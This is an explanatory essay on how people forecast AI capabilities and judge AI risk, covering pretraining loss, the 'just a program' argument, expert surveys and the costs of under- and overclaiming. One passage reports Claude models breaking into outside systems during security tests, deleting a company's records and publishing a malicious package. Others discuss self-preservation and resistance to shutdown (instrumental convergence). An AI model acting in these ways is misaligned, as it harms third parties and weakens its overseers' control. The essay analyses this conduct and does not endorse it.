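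A year later, in a podcast interview, he said that AI's progress had upset some of his core beliefs. He had expected machines to need centuries to approach the human mind, and he now thought they might soon surpass it. He had also never imagined that deep thinking could come from a feedforward network, because its signals travel only from input to output, whereas his books had explained the self as a loop in which a system perceives and acts on itself. He said he still could not make sense of it, but "that just shows that I'm naive."

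Hofstadter's case is the best example here of a correct fact about a mechanism lowering an expert's expectations. He was right that signals go one way through a transformer's layers in a single pass. But the model also reads back each token it writes, which creates a kind of loop that his description left out. He did not give this loop as a reason for changing his mind, and was instead persuaded by what the models could do.

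His case also shows how hard it is to identify a cause from what someone remembers. He had been working on a different approach to AI for decades and had a stake in it being needed. He had also seen GPT-3 give silly answers, which were direct evidence that the model was weak.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville reported a smaller change in his view. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says this was probably true then, but that the models are now close. He had suspected they were the wrong tool because they did not seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he dropped that objection once they could solve important open problems in mathematics. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents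 had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, other people who extrapolated from the trend in scores had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. De Neufville's doubt about the method was a reason to expect scores to fall below that trend, but they didn't.

Some people underrated future machines because they were wrong about how those machines would work. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright recalls thinking in 1983 that people would have to explicitly build the connection between words and meaning into a machine. Today's models learn to represent what words mean by predicting text, without developers giving them anything like a dictionary. Wright would have expected more of such a machine if he had better understood how it could learn.

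### Can training loss forecast what a model will do?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large amount of data. He therefore proposes to track progress by measuring how well models predict. Sceptics often draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact, treating "it predicts the next word" as a reason to expect little.

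His measure is log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss, calculated on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen in training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. Raising e to the power of minus the loss turns each into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the token that came next:

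| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

These differences look small because they are averages over every token, including the many that are easy to guess, but they add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a 1,000-token program a probability about 10⁶⁵ times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91 does (e^(0.15 × 1,000)).

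Even so, nobody could have predicted the third column from the first. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) points out that the figure measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he is fascinated by how well it tracks performance. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics after seeing the results. Its expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a real forecast, but "transformative" is too vague to score unless somebody first lists the tasks.

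The rate at which the loss is falling suggests when that forecast might be tested. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

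That calculation assumes that the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong offers a more ordinary explanation for the change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it fixed the problem, two years of improvements arrived together. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten out. So far, too few of the models in the data come after the bend to tell which explanation is right.

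A forecaster who relied on the earlier part of the curve would have badly underestimated later progress. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reported growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures partly support that account of the period, since Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. But AI kept improving. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged. Caputo did not expect a general halt, because he saw that companies were turning to reasoning instead.

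### What the loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he explains that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so the model's final capabilities can diverge from that forecast.

His main evidence is a set of OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on its own version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

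| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Epoch has estimated that the best models gain 16.6 points a year, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress that the loss does not reflect. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had reasons to criticize its measure, but Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's own models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

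Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability, but not an upper one. A low loss is a reason to expect a model to be able to do a lot, but a high loss is a poor reason to say what it can't do. The argument "its loss is only 0.90, so it can't solve this" therefore fails in much the same way as a "just X" argument. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable.

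Ivanov also estimated how much the loss misses. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights developers had published, measured how well the underlying pretrained models predicted text, and fitted a formula of this form:

score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The value of c was 6.9 points a year, so a model released a year later scored about 7 points higher even if its pretrained version predicted text no better. The best models of this type improved by 13.3 points a year. Pretraining loss therefore left about half of this improvement unexplained, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so loss is a useful predictor when combined with the date. Ivanov warns that the estimate may not apply to the leading companies' unpublished models.

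The mismatch has gone the other way too. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in early 2026, but according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch's index nor METR's shows a change of pace then. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance in a long chain of thought, and that this ability can rise or fall independently of the loss. The report gives a wider range for the acceleration in loss, from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

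Knowing which models were trained to reason has already improved a statistical account of progress. In another analysis, Epoch AI tested how well different curves predicted capability data left out of the fitting. On three of four measures, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster in 2025 could have used this to expect rapid progress, as long as companies kept training models to reason. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models in 2023, because there were none to measure, and the next change in training may require another new line.

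## Does calling AI "just a program" distort judgements of its risk?

People who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Some dismiss the danger with an argument that doesn't depend on capability at all:

1. An AI system is just a program.
2. A program has no mind.
3. Without a mind, it has no goals.
4. Without goals, it is no danger to us.

Scott Aaronson named this way of thinking "Justaism". In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he imitates people who call GPT "justa gigantic autocomplete" and conclude that an AI takeover is "justa science-fiction fantasy". When a visitor to his blog wrote that GPT only seems to learn, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation. He thinks people who argue this way confuse the empirical question of whether AI will outperform people at every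 task or threaten human existence with the philosophical question of whether it will ever "truly think". Someone can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other.

Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, but he didn't use this distinction to argue that disaster was likely. He also took seriously the possibilities that AI progress would fizzle out, and that AI would far surpass people without mistreating them.

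### Searle's version of the argument

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other", and Fortune (2023) quotes him as writing that "it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive".

The philosopher John Searle made a more careful case in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the dangers of advanced AI. Searle relied on his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching symbols and produces sensible Chinese answers without understanding them. He argued that this shows running a program is not enough for understanding. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his conclusion that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He therefore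 saw no real danger that they would rise up and kill us "all by themselves".

Searle thought computers could do harm. He said it was easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human in sight, and he accepted that a computer needs no consciousness to fly a plane or win at chess. He argued only that a *maliciously motivated* machine must have real malice, which requires consciousness.

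Someone who shares Searle's view of consciousness should probably accept that claim, but it doesn't address Bostrom's argument. MIRI, an institute that studies risks from advanced AI, points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine is conscious. The scenario that most concerns him is one in which a machine becomes extremely good at planning and treats people as resources or competition because that helps it carry out its task, not because it hates them.

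The roboticist Rodney Brooks also assumed that a dangerous AI would need something like a human will. He wrote in 2014 that with spectacular luck we might have AI "with the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, and told people to relax. Nobody could check this forecast, because there is no agreed test of how much intentionality a machine has. Brooks would have told us more about the danger by predicting what machines would be able to do.

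### Can a machine without desires have goals?

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't find the Chinese room convincing but accepts it for the sake of argument. Even if a machine can't have real desires, he says, it can still have "z-desires" (the z stands for "zombie"), whatever internal structures make it behave as if it had desires.

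His example is a chess program that gives each position a score and adjusts its scoring rules by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may learn to give high scores to positions with both rooks on the c-file when the pawns are arranged in certain ways. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. A philosopher can call this a z-desire instead of a desire, but the opponent still has to respond to the rooks. Dennett made much the same point about chess computers in 1971.

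Häggström gives good reason to reject the inference from "no mind" to "no goals", at least if having a goal means reliably acting to bring something about. If it means feeling a desire, a system without a mind may indeed have no goals, but it is then much harder to argue that a system without goals poses no danger.

He goes further and compares the chess program to Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-making machine, which decides to wipe out humanity because people would get in its way. If a program can form a z-desire about rooks, he asks, why couldn't a superintelligent one form a z-desire to kill us? The comparison shows that a lack of real desires wouldn't prevent this, but it doesn't show that such a z-desire is likely, since the chess program can only make legal chess moves. A machine that planned against humanity would also need to understand people, be able to act in the world, and stand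 to gain from harming us. Whether future machines will meet those conditions depends on their capability, training and what people connect them to, not on whether they are conscious.

### Can a machine be dangerous without hostility?

Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, replied to Brooks and others that a program whose objective covers only some of the things we care about will often push the others to extreme values.

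Consider a program that divides 100 units of water between crops, c, and a river, r. Its designers tell it to maximise the harvest:

H = 5c, where c + r = 100

But the people who live there also care about the river, so the value to them is

V = 5c + 60√r

| Water for crops | Water for the river | Harvest (H) | Value to people (V) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 36 | 320 | 680 |
| 80 | 20 | 400 | 668 |
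| 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The first row is best for the people, but the program selects the last one and dries up the river, without any hostility towards the fish. A less capable program that never got beyond the second row would have done little harm, while one better at maximising the harvest does more. Someone who underrates the program's capability could therefore also underrate its danger, even if they are right about whether it has a mind.

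Russell also argues that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its assigned task. AI safety researchers call this tendency *instrumental convergence*. The water program doesn't illustrate it, because it can't represent being switched off, let alone prevent it. Russell's claim applies only to systems that can plan much more broadly. One can doubt that training will produce such systems, but that doubt has to rest on how the systems behave or what training rewards, not just on the fact that they are programs.

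Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argues that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google put so much effort into making its self-driving cars safe because computers that drive cars can hurt people, whether or not they want to.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model deleted a company's records, and another published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

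The company's records were gone whether or not Claude has a mind, so these incidents count against inferring "no danger" from "no goals of its own". They are not evidence that AI systems will develop hostile aims that nobody gave them. People can take the incidents seriously and still reject predictions of catastrophe. Lehmann's guest in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026) discusses what the incidents did and did not show, and thinks the people who predict catastrophe are wrong.

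### Tool or agent?

Even if the argument is bad, people who think of AI as a tool might worry less about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found their beliefs formed two clusters. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without their own goals also tended to think warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that we could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Experts in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. They expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

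Severin Field also compared experts by occupation. These are their average levels of agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
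| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated and 1.6 points apart on whether we can turn AIs off, but only about half a point apart on whether AIs will have their own goals. They seem to have disagreed mainly about whether people could stay in control. This conclusion is tentative because every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

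Some experts who held the tool view still thought catastrophic risks deserved concern. Across the whole sample, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since people can cause a catastrophe with a tool.

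Field's results don't show that thinking of AI as a tool makes people less worried. People who are already unworried may find the word "tool" natural, or a third factor, such as years of engineering work on systems that follow instructions, could produce both beliefs. Field emphasises unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because worried people have more reason to read about AI's dangers.

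The sample adds to the uncertainty, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported his study.

Field did include an experiment, in which he randomly assigned each participant to read one of four texts, among them an excerpt by Russell about the dangers of AI and a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The last part of the survey was reached by 87 people, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also didn't compare a text that presented AI as a tool with one that presented it as an agent, so it could not have isolated the effect of that framing.

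Two findings fit the idea that understanding how AI works makes people less worried about it. The safety researchers said they knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts than the other experts did, and in Tully's research, members of the public with higher AI literacy reported a little less fear of AI. But the people with higher literacy also rated AI as more capable, so their lower fear can't simply have come from thinking it could do little.

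An experiment like Chen's could directly test the effect of this framing. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch a video that presents an AI system as either a tool or an agent, then ask them to estimate how often the system will do something harmful, such as deleting files that its user told it to leave alone. The researchers would then run the system to see which group's estimates were more accurate.

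### The danger of underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argues that researchers who understate what language systems can do leave people unprepared for the systems' effects. He found that published papers understated these abilities in several ways, often while trying to resist hype.

One was to present the failures of old systems as limits of current ones. In 2017 two researchers showed that adding text to reading-comprehension questions could fool the best systems, though it didn't fool people. On one set of altered questions, the strongest system they studied scored 39 out of 100, while a 2019 system scored 69, which halved the error rate. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as if it described "current deep learning systems". Bowman also took a random sample of ten 2021 conference papers that analysed language models,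 and none studied a model newer than summer 2019. The delay could matter a great deal, because BERT, a 2018 model and the only one that half of those papers examined, scored slightly below chance on a common-sense test on which a newer model scored 96%.

As Bowman notes, Bender and Koller's argument about meaning does not by itself predict how well a system will do on a written task, but several later papers cited them as though they had found that models perform badly.

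Bowman thinks such mistakes do harm in two ways. The first concerns systems already in use. Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications, and researchers tell its managers that the model doesn't understand language. The managers can see that it does what they bought it to do, so they stop trusting the researchers. When the same researchers warn, correctly this time, that the model discriminates against some applicants, the managers are less likely to listen.

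Underrating AI also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. People can't plan for mass surveillance, disinformation or disruption to jobs if they don't know what current systems can do. Even a modest error can change a decision. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 2%. An organisation that puts the chance at 1% because "it's just autocomplete" will not buy it. If the true chance is 5%, that organisation has saved $1 million but accepted an average loss of $2.5 million.

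Bowman's examples show that researchers made misleading claims. He doesn't measure whether those claims caused anyone to ignore a warning or skip a precaution, so that part of his case is plausible but untested. A more recent political version of the argument is also plausible but untested. *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) argues that the political left has convinced itself to mock and ignore AI, and so has ceded the debate to the right.

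### The danger of overclaiming

Overrating AI can also hurt people, and Bowman agrees that hype encourages reckless use of AI where the stakes are high. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) criticises the media and even some researchers for crediting AI systems with understanding, general reasoning or sentience without good grounds. Users already tend to do this, as the ELIZA effect shows, and Chen's participants often followed a model's answer even when it contradicted itself.

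Hospitals have misjudged a much simpler system than a chatbot. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Better evidence of what the tool could do would have lowered people's opinion of it and protected patients.

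Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also blames the name "AI". People use it for programs that predict protein shapes, recommend films and play chess, and for programs that supposedly tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. She argues that grouping them together suggests they are all one technology. Someone who has heard about AI's success with proteins may then trust a program that judges faces, though that success is no evidence that it works.

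Bender's work also shows that people who call AI "just X" don't always think it is harmless. She and her colleagues called language models stochastic parrots in a paper about their dangers. Someone who takes this view may worry about AI as much as Bostrom does, but about different things, such as prejudiced answers or a doctor trusting a wrong one. The argument that AI is safe because it is "just a program" fails here too, since a machine can do harm because it is less capable than its users think.

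Some critics add that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from such problems. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, says that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong and that working in it makes them less reliable commentators. After a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic said on television that humanity might not be here in five years, Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that AI is already doing harm and that constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

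Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used survey experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. Participants were more concerned about present problems, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophe, and the warnings did not reduce this concern.

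This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that each person has a fixed amount of worry and fear of catastrophe uses it up. It is weaker evidence against Marcus and Ball, who are complaining about public debate. Legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so warnings of catastrophe could crowd out other subjects there even if readers can worry about both, and surveys of the public can't settle whether that happens.

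Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that stories about AI developing a will to survive reveal more about us than about language models. That may be true of many of them, but Russell's argument about incomplete objectives doesn't depend on a machine wanting to live, so anyone who rejects it needs a separate reason.

### Expecting fast progress without expecting catastrophe

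People can think predictions of catastrophe are exaggerated without dismissing AI as "just a program". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in 2025, when they called AI a "normal" technology and included electricity and the internet in the same category.

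Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but each drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They want to know how regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe, rather than treating the delay as a reason to relax. They also criticise people who protect existing institutions for their own sake, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

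They favour many kinds of defence against AI risk, and *alignment*, or making AI systems behave as people intend, is only one. They call *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. For example, a company with good backups can restore its records whether a person or an AI system deleted them.

One objection to their view is that institutions may slow useful applications more than harmful ones. A hospital needs approval before it uses a new AI system to treat patients, but a thief can use one to break into the hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Slow institutions are therefore a better reason to expect gradual change in medicine or employment than to expect few sudden attacks. Kapoor and colleagues can accept much of this, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available and argue for resilience partly for that reason.

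A larger uncertainty is whether AI will take over AI research. If it did, capabilities might improve much faster than institutions could respond. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, so they should see if the gap begins to close.
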